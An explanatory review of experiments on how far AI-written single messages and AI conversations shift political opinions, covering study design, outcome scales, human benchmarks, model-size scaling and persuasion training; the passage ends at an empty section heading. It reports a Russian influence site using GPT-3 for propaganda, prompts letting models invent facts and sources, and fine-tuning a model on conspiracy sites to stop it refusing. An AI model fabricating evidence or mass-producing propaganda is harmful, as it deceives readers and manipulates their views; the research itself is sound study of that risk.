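# How persuasive single AI-written messages are, and how AI conversations compare

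## What does a single-message experiment measure?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in response to instructions. It can write 200 words in favour of a carbon tax within seconds, or argue for the tax with a person for as long as the person keeps replying. Since late 2021, researchers have run randomised experiments to measure how much each kind of writing changes people's opinions. Much of the early work used a single message, also called a static message, which is a fixed text that a person reads but cannot reply to. Later experiments used a conversation, an exchange of several turns in which the AI answers what the person writes.

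Suppose a conversation with an AI raises people's support for a policy by ten points on a 100-point scale. Part of that rise may come from arguments the AI could just as well have put in a leaflet, and part from the exchange itself, in which the AI answers a person's particular doubts. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a "static arm", another group of participants who read one text by the same model on the same issue. If the text alone raises support by seven points, the conversation added three. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) included static arms in two of its three studies for this purpose.

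Static text also matters in its own right, because much political writing reaches people in forms they cannot answer. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) lists emails, text messages, social media posts, pamphlets and brief articles. A campaign can send one good text to a million people without needing each of them to take part in a conversation.

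### The steps of an experiment

Researchers usually measure the effect of a single message with a survey experiment. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, defines this as an experiment conducted within a survey. The PNAS study shows the usual sequence. The researchers first choose an issue and write a statement about it that people can support or oppose, such as "The U.S. should abolish the electoral college". They ask a model for a text of about 200 words arguing for the statement. They then recruit participants from an online panel, who give their age, education and party and must pass an attention check. Software randomly assigns each participant to an issue and a group. The treated group reads the text, and the control group receives no persuasion on the issue. Everyone then reports how far they support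 the statement, in this case by answering four questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages:

persuasive effect = mean opinion of the treated group − mean opinion of the control group

If the treated group averages 56 and the control group 50, the effect is 6 points. Because people are randomly assigned to read the text or not, the two groups start out alike on average in party, age, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap wider than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. The 6 points are an average, so everyone may have moved by 6, or one reader in ten may have moved by 60 while the rest didn't move.

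Control groups differ from study to study. In the PNAS study, the control group saw no message. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), the control group read a neutral text, for instance on the history of skiing, so that both groups had read something. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) took its control data from people's answers on topics they had read no article about. In the conversation experiment *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which matches the two groups on both the experience of talking to an AI and the time it takes.

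When one experiment has a control group, a static arm and a conversation arm, the control mean cancels out of the comparison between text and conversation:

(conversation − control) − (text − control) = conversation − text

The control group is still needed to calculate what share of the whole effect the text would have produced. That share is one effect divided by another, and both effects are measured against the control group.

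### Asking once or asking twice

The PNAS study and Goldstein and colleagues asked for opinions only after the reading, an after-only design. Bai and colleagues asked before and after. With two answers from each person, the effect becomes a difference between changes:

persuasive effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar at the start, so both designs are meant to measure the same quantity. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also asked readers for their ratings twice, but its score is the change in those readers' own ratings, and no control group rated the same claims.

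Asking people for their views before the message as well as after it makes the estimate more precise. People start with views scattered over the whole scale, and an effect of three points is small beside that scatter. Knowing where each person began lets the researcher remove much of it. If the before and after answers correlate at r, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − r². At r = 0.8 that is 0.36, so the experiment needs only about a third as many people. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) report that an after-only design needs around 1,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). A before-and-after design needs about 200 to 600.

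Many researchers nevertheless avoided asking for people's opinions both before and after the message. The first question might make people think about the issue before they read anything, or make them reluctant to contradict themselves a few minutes later. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking only afterward. Jordan and colleagues then ran a larger test, with 13,163 respondents and six well-known experiments in each of three samples. They found that effects were usually slightly smaller when people had answered twice, as happened in 16 of the 18 comparisons. One experiment told people that foreign aid takes about 1% of the US federal budget. In the probability sample, this raised support for aid by 8.9 points out of 100 when people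 were asked only afterward and by 6.5 when they were asked twice, though chance could explain this difference.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking participants for their views both before and after the message in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. But the bias makes published studies harder to compare. A three-point effect in a before-and-after study and a four-point effect in an after-only study could come from equally persuasive texts.

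### Why the numbers do not line up

Differences in outcome scales make these experiments harder to compare than differences in design do. Bai and colleagues expected small effects, so they measured support on a fine 101-point scale, and they found effects of about 2 to 4 points. Anthropic used ratings from 1 to 7. Goldstein and colleagues mainly reported the share of people who agreed with a claim, which rose from 24.4% in the control data to 43.5% among readers of the AI's articles. That 19-point rise doesn't mean the articles were six times as persuasive as messages that moved support by 3 points, because the two numbers measure different things. The wording adds to the confusion. Both the PNAS study and Goldstein and colleagues report effects in "percentage points", but in the PNAS study these are points on an opinion scale, while Goldstein and colleagues are counting people out of every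 hundred.

A constructed example shows how much the two can differ. In it, two groups of 100 people would have answered identically without the text, and the text raises every reader's support by exactly 4 points. Anyone above 50 counts as agreeing.

| People in each group | Answer without the text | Answer after the text |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 34 |
| 30 | 48 | 52 |
| 30 | 70 | 74 |
| Mean | 47.4 | 51.4 |
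| Share who agree | 30% | 60% |

The mean rises by 4 points, and the share who agree doubles because 30 people started just below the threshold for agreement. If those 30 had started at 40, the same 4-point effect would have left the share at 30%. The rise in agreement therefore depends on where people started as well as on how far the text moved them.

Real data show the same divergence. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Averaged over three questions, it moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 points when rescaled to 0–100. On the tuition question alone, the share of supporters rose by about 13 percentage points.

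Rescaling in this way (one step on a 1–7 rating equals 16.7 points out of 100) makes only the units comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven studies, whose outcomes include attitude change, compliance, policy support and readers' own ratings of how persuasive a message was. Those ratings are a poor substitute for the other outcomes. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks actual changes of mind. Experiments also differ in the issues they test. Goldstein and colleagues asked about claims such as Saudi Arabia having promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, on which few people can have had a settled view. Bai and colleagues tested issues including a ban on assault weapons, on which many Americans have settled views.

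Even within one experiment, the same result can be described accurately in several ways. Suppose a static message has an effect of 7 points and a conversation has an effect of 10. The conversation's effect is 3 points larger, which makes it 43% more persuasive (3 ÷ 7). The static message has 70% of the conversation's effect. The 43% figure compares the sizes of the two effects and does not mean that the conversation persuaded 43% of the people in it.

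The difference in points between two effects depends on the rating scale, but the percentage gain does not. Effects of 7 and 10 points on a 0–100 scale become 0.42 and 0.60 on a 1–7 scale, and the gain is still 43%. However, a percentage gain can be large just because the smaller effect is close to zero. A rise from 1 point to 4 is also 3 points, but it is a gain of 300%, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether much opinion moved. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports both figures, and for one model the advantage of conversation was 2.94 points, or 41%.

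### Limits common to these experiments

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a "demand effect." In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for this by repeating five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them the purpose in advance. On average, this did not change the results. Paying participants to answer as the researchers expected changed some results, but not the average.

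One reason may be that many participants don't notice the hypothesis, so they can't help confirm it. Gaurav Sood, quoted in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), points to Mummolo and Peterson's own checks, in which telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could identify it by at most 25 percentage points, and often by less than 10. This is less reassuring for persuasion studies, because someone who rates a claim, reads an argument for it and rates it again can easily guess the aim. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its participants may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable. It also suspects that giving a first rating made participants shift less, since most moved by one step or not at all. The shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues measured suggests that this second effect is usually stronger.

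The newest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the bias from participants trying to please the researcher is probably limited and that good design normally deals with it. Comparisons between two static texts are even less vulnerable, because any wish to please should inflate both effects equally. The bias is less certain to cancel out when a text is compared with a conversation, since people may feel more need to be agreeable to a partner who replies.

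The more serious limit is that participants are paid to read the message, and those who fail an attention check are excluded from the results. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. These experiments guarantee the first step and measure only the second. If a text moves its readers by 6 points but only 5% of a population reads it, the average shift in that population is about 0.3 points. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that people who choose to read the text are as open to it as paid participants. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that research has concentrated on the effect per reader and neglected the number of readers.

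Experiments may well overstate real-world persuasion more for conversations than for single messages, since a conversation takes more effort than glancing at a post. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could leave after two turns and still receive their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have such demanding political conversations outside a survey.

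Finally, most of these experiments ask for the opinion within minutes, when the argument is fresh. Chen and colleagues asked their participants again after five weeks. The chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 of a step, and the effect of a fixed three-minute video of a human advocate had fallen from 0.349 to 0.196, so each was a little under three-fifths of its original size. A change in stated opinion also may not lead to action, and Anthropic did not observe what its readers did afterwards. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions as well as what attitudes they stated, and found that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on what people did.

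## Is an AI-written message as persuasive as one written by a person?

Researchers can use a control group to tell whether an AI's text changed readers' opinions, but not whether a person's text would have done as well. To test that, they need a human benchmark, which is a text written by a person that argues for the same position and is given to another randomly chosen group of readers. The choice of writer matters a great deal, because an LLM that is as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public may still be much less persuasive than a professional.

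### Against real propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues compared articles written by GPT-3 davinci, an early LLM from OpenAI, with six real propaganda articles. Journalists or researchers had traced the real articles, which were between 151 and 308 words long, to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts that were much too long or too short, but did not otherwise screen them for quality.

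In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each rated one-sentence summaries of four topics without reading anything, then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated the summaries of those topics too. One summary stated that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, and another that Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the summary |
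|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two off-target articles | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best-scoring article on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unchecked articles had 83% of the original articles' effect (19.1 ÷ 23.0). Two of the 18 never made the intended point. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap was small enough for chance to explain. In a later policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues attribute the gap to those two articles, which is a little too strong because removing them closes only 2.1 of the 3.9 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the AI's effect as 21.2 points against 23 for real propaganda, which matches the figure after a person had removed the two articles (45.6 − 24.4).

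For the edited prompt, the researchers imagined a propagandist fluent in English, so they corrected the sample articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with a plain summary of its point. The result was 46.4%, again too close to the original to tell apart. But readers later rated their agreement with that same summary, which may have given GPT-3 an advantage over the original authors. Goldstein and colleagues saw this problem and also asked readers whether the articles were trustworthy and well written. GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists on both.

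The 52.7% in the last row is the only figure that puts the AI ahead of the propagandists, and it is inflated. The researchers picked the article on each topic that had won the most agreement, then used that same agreement as its score. An article can score highest because it is persuasive or because its readers happened to be agreeable, and picking the top scorer selects for both.

When the best of several articles is chosen by its score, luck can inflate that score. Suppose three articles would each win 46% agreement from the whole population, and 200 people read each one. The measured shares will scatter around 46% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of the three will be, on average, 0.85 standard errors above the true value, so the "best" article will score about 49% even though all three are equally good. Averaging over six topics doesn't remove the extra 3 points,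 because picking the highest score biases the result upward on each topic.

Tom Stafford, who reviewed the study in the newsletter *Reasonable People* in 2024, dismissed the comparison for this reason. The original propaganda also had only one article per topic, so there was no best of three to pick. A fair test would use half the readers to choose the best article and the other half to score it. Propagandists might well gain something by testing articles this way, but the study can't show how much.

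### Against members of the public

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. The first two compared AI messages with messages by ordinary people, one on banning smoking in public places and the other on banning assault weapons. The third covered a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration, but had no human-written messages. GPT-3 wrote the AI messages for the first experiment, and its successor GPT-3.5 wrote those for the other two.

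For each of the first two studies, the researchers collected 50 messages from members of an online panel, who got the same instruction as the model. All the writers already supported the policy, and the researchers promised $100 to the most persuasive writer. The table gives effects in points on the 0–100 support scale.

| Study | AI message | Human message | AI message chosen by a person | AI minus human (95% confidence interval) |
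|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) |
| 2: assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |
| 3: four policies | 3.15 | – | – | – |

The AI-written messages were slightly more persuasive than the human-written ones in one study and slightly less persuasive in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI's messages were almost a fifth longer, which may have made them more persuasive.

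For the column of chosen messages, 300 people in each study read five AI messages apiece and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. They chose before anyone had measured the effects, so their choices don't have the flaw in the 52.7% figure. Across both studies, the chosen messages beat unselected AI messages by 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. A gain of 0.94 would be useful, since a whole message has an effect of only 2 to 4 points, but the true gain could be zero.

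In Study 2, 94.4% of those who read an unselected AI message thought some kind of human author had written it, as did 94.7% of those who read a human message. On 0–100 scales, readers rated the AI messages' authors as better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5), less angry (7.3) and less inclined to tell stories (9.4) than the human messages' authors. The texts differed in similar ways. Words such as "I" made up 0.66% of the human messages and 0.01% of the AI ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI persuaded more through facts and reasoning and the human writers more through originality, but they warn that this rests on correlations between readers' impressions and their changes of opinion, which can't establish a cause.

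### Why one study found 19 points and the other 3

The different units explain part of the gap, and the topics probably matter too. When an article reports an obscure claim, a reader can easily move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". Stafford imagines such a reader thinking, "I guess I agree it might be". On a familiar policy such as an assault weapons ban, another 250 words add little to what people have already heard.

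Neither team varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. But the gap between the studies is similar for the human-written texts. Real propaganda raised agreement by 23 points, and the panel members' messages raised support by 2 to 3. The gap must therefore come mainly from what the researchers asked and how they scored it, and we can learn little from it about whether GPT-3 was better at propaganda than at policy.

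### How much does a tie prove?

When a difference is not significant, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a fairly large one. In Bai and colleagues' second study, the human messages had an effect of 2.35 points. The interval for the difference runs from a 1.74-point disadvantage for the AI, which would leave it with about a quarter of the human effect, to the AI being about 30% more persuasive than the human writers. To show that two texts are equivalent, researchers must first say how small a difference they would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

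Bai and colleagues do report some positive evidence that AI-written and human-written messages are equally persuasive. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favour "no difference" by about 25 to 1 in the first study and 23 to 1 in the second. However, these ratios depend on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts. If it assumes a large one, the ratio can favour "no difference" even when a small difference exists.

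The human-written messages in both studies were also fairly easy to match. Only 38.7% of Goldstein and colleagues' readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, and barely half thought it well written. Bai and colleagues' writers had a reason to try hard, but they weren't professionals, and the researchers expected that experts might be more persuasive than the AI.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested GPT-4 against eight consultants from US political consulting firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages, three for each side of three disputed issues, and GPT-4 wrote 18 from a similar instruction. The researchers surveyed 4,955 Democrats and Republicans in late 2023. On average, GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing for a statement and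 by 2.35 points when arguing against one.

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points |
|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.14 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.39 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 6.27 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.86 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | −0.07 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.49 |

GPT-4's lead comes almost entirely from the first three positions, which are conservative positions in the US. The differences on the other three could be due to chance. All eight consultants were Democrats because the researchers struggled to recruit conservatives. Half of the consultants' messages therefore argued against their own side. They don't seem to have put less effort into these, as their right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and their left-leaning ones 188. But they may have been worse at arguing for positions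 they didn't hold.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that consultants often work in teams over several weeks, and may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. Each position also had only three messages, so a single weak one counts for a third of the average. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 matched these professionals at persuasive writing, but in a format that may not have suited them. This was still a harder test than the AI had passed before. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a clear AI advantage over experts in conversation.

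By this time readers had begun to suspect AI authorship, but they were no better at telling AI messages from human ones. According to the study's supplementary materials, 27.1% of those who read GPT-4's ordinary messages named an AI as the likely author, but so did 25.0% of those who read only the consultants' messages. Labeling the messages correctly might not have changed their persuasiveness much, since *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that readers were no less persuaded when they knew the source.

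Newer models are slightly but clearly more persuasive than ordinary writers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposition. One of three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then used the writer's notes to write another version, which the writer could edit. In June 2026, 7,996 other people gave their opinions before and after reading a selection of both kinds of paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did.

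This figure comes from pairs that Röttger and colleagues selected, not from everything people wrote. They chose the 200 pairs in which AI help had most changed how earlier readers saw the writer, and the 200 in which it had changed this least. The AI's advantage was 2.87 points in the first set, and they found no significant difference in the second. AI help also changed readers' impressions most where the person's own paragraph was weak. The size of the AI's advantage therefore depends on which people it is compared with. The people in this study were explaining their own opinions and weren't offered a $100 prize for changing anyone else's.

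### The pooled evidence

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines 12 separate results from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference is 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. The seven studies include those by Goldstein and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, so the meta-analysis doesn't independently confirm their findings. It leaves out the comparison with political consultants.

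The pooled difference is close to zero and its interval is narrow, but the interval still leaves room for a difference that would matter, because persuasive effects are small on this scale too. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval runs from 1.4 points in favour of human writers to 2.8 points in favour of the AI. In Bai and colleagues' studies, a whole message shifted answers by 2 to 4 points.

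AI did better than people in some settings and worse in others, and about 76% of the variation among the 12 results behind the average is more than chance would produce. One possible reason is the format, since seven of the results come from static messages and five from interactive exchanges. When the researchers looked at format alone, AI's standing relative to people was 0.048 standard deviations lower with static messages, which was not a significant difference. When they also accounted for the model and the subject area, the gap grew to 0.494 standard deviations and was highly significant.

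The larger figure deserves little trust. The researchers estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and warn that this can fit chance patterns in the data. The same calculation puts GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4 in persuasiveness relative to humans, which is hard to believe. The static and interactive results also come from different studies with different topics and human opponents, so the comparison between them is not randomized.

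### A propaganda site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a case outside the laboratory. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied stories almost word for word from other sites, such as the Russian state outlet RT. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories with a chosen slant. They accidentally left some of the model's notes in the published articles, including a note that the tone was critical of US support for the war in Ukraine.

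To see whether the articles had become less persuasive, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten from before the site switched to AI and ten from after, all about the war in Ukraine, and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This comparison is looser than the one Goldstein and colleagues made, because the two sets covered different stories and argued for different claims. But both sets consisted of articles that real propagandists had chosen to publish.

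The larger change was in volume. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand, on a wider range of topics, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out that other changes behind the scenes contributed. Most of these articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operators planted invented stories among them, such as one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. For that purpose, the AI only needed to write about as well as a person and much faster.

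## Do larger and newer models write more persuasive messages?

Most of the models in those comparisons, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, are now several generations old. If later models write more persuasively, the finding that AI messages are about as persuasive as human ones is out of date. A larger model has more parameters, the values that training adjusts. A newer model is not always larger, but its training data and methods usually differ from its predecessor's. Two studies from 2024 and 2025 examined whether larger and newer models are more persuasive, and their main findings seem to conflict.

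### Successive versions of Claude

In April 2024 Anthropic compared five of its own models. Two were small, cheap "compact" models (Claude Instant 1.2 and the newer Claude 3 Haiku), and three were larger "frontier" models (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side, 56 in all. The models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Three people per claim did the same, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. The study had 3,832 participants. Readers rated a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument for it.

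Within each class of model, every new generation scored higher than the last. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the models. The human writers scored slightly higher than Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable.

The models were instructed in four ways, which were to make a compelling case to a sceptical reader, to combine rhetorical techniques as an expert would, to use logical reasoning, or to argue with freedom to invent facts, statistics and sources. The instruction that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments overall, and evidence and logic worked better than rhetoric and emotion. Each model's score is an average over all four instructions, so it includes arguments in which the model was allowed to invent facts, while Anthropic gave its human writers no such explicit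 permission. Without those arguments, Opus would probably have scored further below the human writers.

Only three people rated each argument. If readers' shifts have a standard deviation of one point, the average of three has a standard error of 0.58 points, which is large compared with most readers' shifts. A single argument's score is therefore mostly noise, so the study can't identify the best arguments. It can rank models, because each model's score averages 672 ratings (56 claims × four instructions × three readers), which reduces the standard error to about 0.04 points.

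The control condition is weaker. Anthropic had people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely moved. This rules out readers who shift their answers at random or agree with whatever they have just read. But people are already certain of such facts, whereas someone unsure about the ethics of space exploration might change a rating after thinking again, or to seem persuadable. A control using the same 56 claims would catch both effects, but this one would miss them, so the ranking of the five models is more reliable than the size of their effects.

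The study also can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Each generation of Claude brought new data and training methods, and Anthropic didn't report parameter counts to compare with the scores. The trend rests on only three steps between generations, one among the compact models and two among the frontier models. Anthropic also listed the single-turn format as a limitation and suggested that back-and-forth exchanges might be more persuasive.

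### Twenty-four models of known and unknown size

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their PNAS experiment, which ran in April and May 2024, to isolate the effect of model size. They took 22 open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with similar designs and training data. All 22 had been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers then gave each one the same post-training on 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good responses. They added two finished commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, and assumed a cautious 300 billion parameters for each.

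Each model wrote three messages on each of ten issues, 720 in total. About three-quarters of the 25,982 US adults who took part read one of these messages, a fifth read nothing, and the rest read one of ten human-written messages that had proved persuasive in an earlier experiment.

Messages from a model of average size in the sample moved opinion by 5.77 points on the 0–100 scale. The effect rose in step with the natural logarithm of the model's size, by 1.26 points per unit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.87. The expected difference between two models is therefore:

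difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

The gain is about 0.9 points (0.5 to 1.3) for a model twice as large and about 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3) for a model ten times as large.

The gain in persuasiveness depends only on the ratio of the models' sizes, so each equal gain takes more added parameters than the last. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion parameters and 2.9 points, while the next 2.9 points take another 630 billion. Hackenburg and colleagues call this "diminishing returns", though 2.9 points is still half the effect of an average message in the study.

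Some small models were nevertheless about as persuasive as the largest. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, and no model significantly outperformed the human-written messages. As with the earlier ties, these results don't rule out real differences of a point or two.

The gain from size also varied by issue. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) report that messages about affirmative action had small effects that soon levelled off as models grew, while messages about veterans' healthcare had much larger effects that kept growing for longer. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, a tenfold increase in size would add between 0.9 and 4.9 points on about two-thirds of issues.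 This variation may partly reflect how far messages of any kind move people on each issue. If every message moves people twice as far on one issue, a larger model's advantage there would also be twice as large.

### The ceiling depends on the curve

A logarithmic curve never levels off, so it can't predict a ceiling. To look for one, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted five kinds of curve to the participants' individual answers, in an analysis they had not preregistered. They compared the curves on AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter in the curve. They also left out each language model in turn and checked how well each curve predicted the omitted model's result. Lower numbers are better in every column.

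| Curve | Beyond the data | AIC, relative to the best | BIC, relative to the best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Levels off | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Levels off | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | Same gain for each tenfold increase | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | Keeps rising | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Levels off | 95.4 | 87.5 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve, which fits best, implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. With the power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. The preregistered slope of 1.26, extended in the same way, gives gains of 2.9 points at 3 trillion and 5.8 at 30 trillion, but it comes from a different estimation method, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with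 the others.

The forecast of a ceiling therefore depends on the evidence for the log-logistic curve. That curve scores much better than the power law on AIC. On BIC, which penalises its extra parameter more heavily, its lead is small and the plain log-linear curve comes second. The prediction errors of the top four curves differ by only about a tenth of a point. It is hard to tell the curves apart with these data because they include only two models above 72 billion parameters, and the size of both is a guess.

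Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at about 1.7 trillion parameters. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that size for both commercial models, the curves that level off fit the data better than the other curves by an even wider margin. But if that figure is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than twice as large as models the study tested, so a small gain at that size would not be surprising.

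The researchers estimate the ceiling at about 12 points for models not specifically trained to persuade, and they note that such training could raise it.

### Why did the larger models do better?

Hackenburg and colleagues also scored the messages on features that might explain why larger models were more persuasive: length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral language, emotional language and task completion. Only task completion predicted which models were persuasive. A message got one point for being legible, one for being on topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. GPT-4 scored all the messages, and it agreed 96% of the time with the scores that two of the researchers gave to 200 of them.

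Models that averaged 2 or less on task completion had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. The smallest models often wrote garbled text, strayed from the issue or argued for the wrong side, while GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. When the researchers held task completion constant, the link between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

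This would fit a simple explanation in which larger models are better at completing the task they are given, and completing it makes their messages more persuasive. Task completion would then "mediate" the effect of size, and models with perfect task completion scores could not become any more persuasive this way. The 2024 version of the paper leaned towards this explanation, saying that task completion appeared to "account for" the larger models' advantage. The published version says only that it may mediate the advantage.

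The more cautious wording is right because the researchers randomly assigned readers to messages but couldn't do the same with task completion across models. If larger models also choose stronger arguments, which nobody scored, those models would mostly be the ones that stay on topic, and the effect of their arguments would look like an effect of task completion. Task completion also rises so closely with model size that their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models.

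A perfect score also requires only that a message be legible and take the assigned side of the assigned issue. Such a message can be dull or badly argued, so models that already get perfect scores could still become much more persuasive.

### Size is only part of what changes between generations

Both studies found that the more advanced models were more persuasive on average and that Claude 3 Opus was roughly as persuasive as human writers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their open models the same post-training and varied the size, whereas Anthropic compared finished products that could differ in other ways as well as size. A new Claude could therefore be more persuasive than the last even if adding parameters no longer helped.

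Ordinary post-training seems to have little effect on how persuasive a model's static messages are. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. They had trained three of these on different public sets of instructions, and Meta had trained the fourth with its own, far more extensive methods. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

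Training a model specifically to persuade may do more. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text, and then on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. In their experiment, 835 Americans rated ten political issues before and after reading a fixed text on each. The extra training on arguments increased the average shift by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations, with no change in the model's size. A final stage of training, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, had no detectable further effect. The researchers had built those pairs from the individual ratings in Anthropic's data, which are very noisy.

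This is weak evidence. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight. They compared against a model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may come from relearning how to write a proper argument. They also found that GPT-4's texts moved readers no further than neutral ones, which contradicts most other experiments. Yet in their supplementary analysis, GPT-4's texts were more persuasive than the neutral ones at every starting attitude they examined, which is hard to reconcile with the almost identical averages.

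In conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training may add more persuasiveness than size does.

### Models released since 2024

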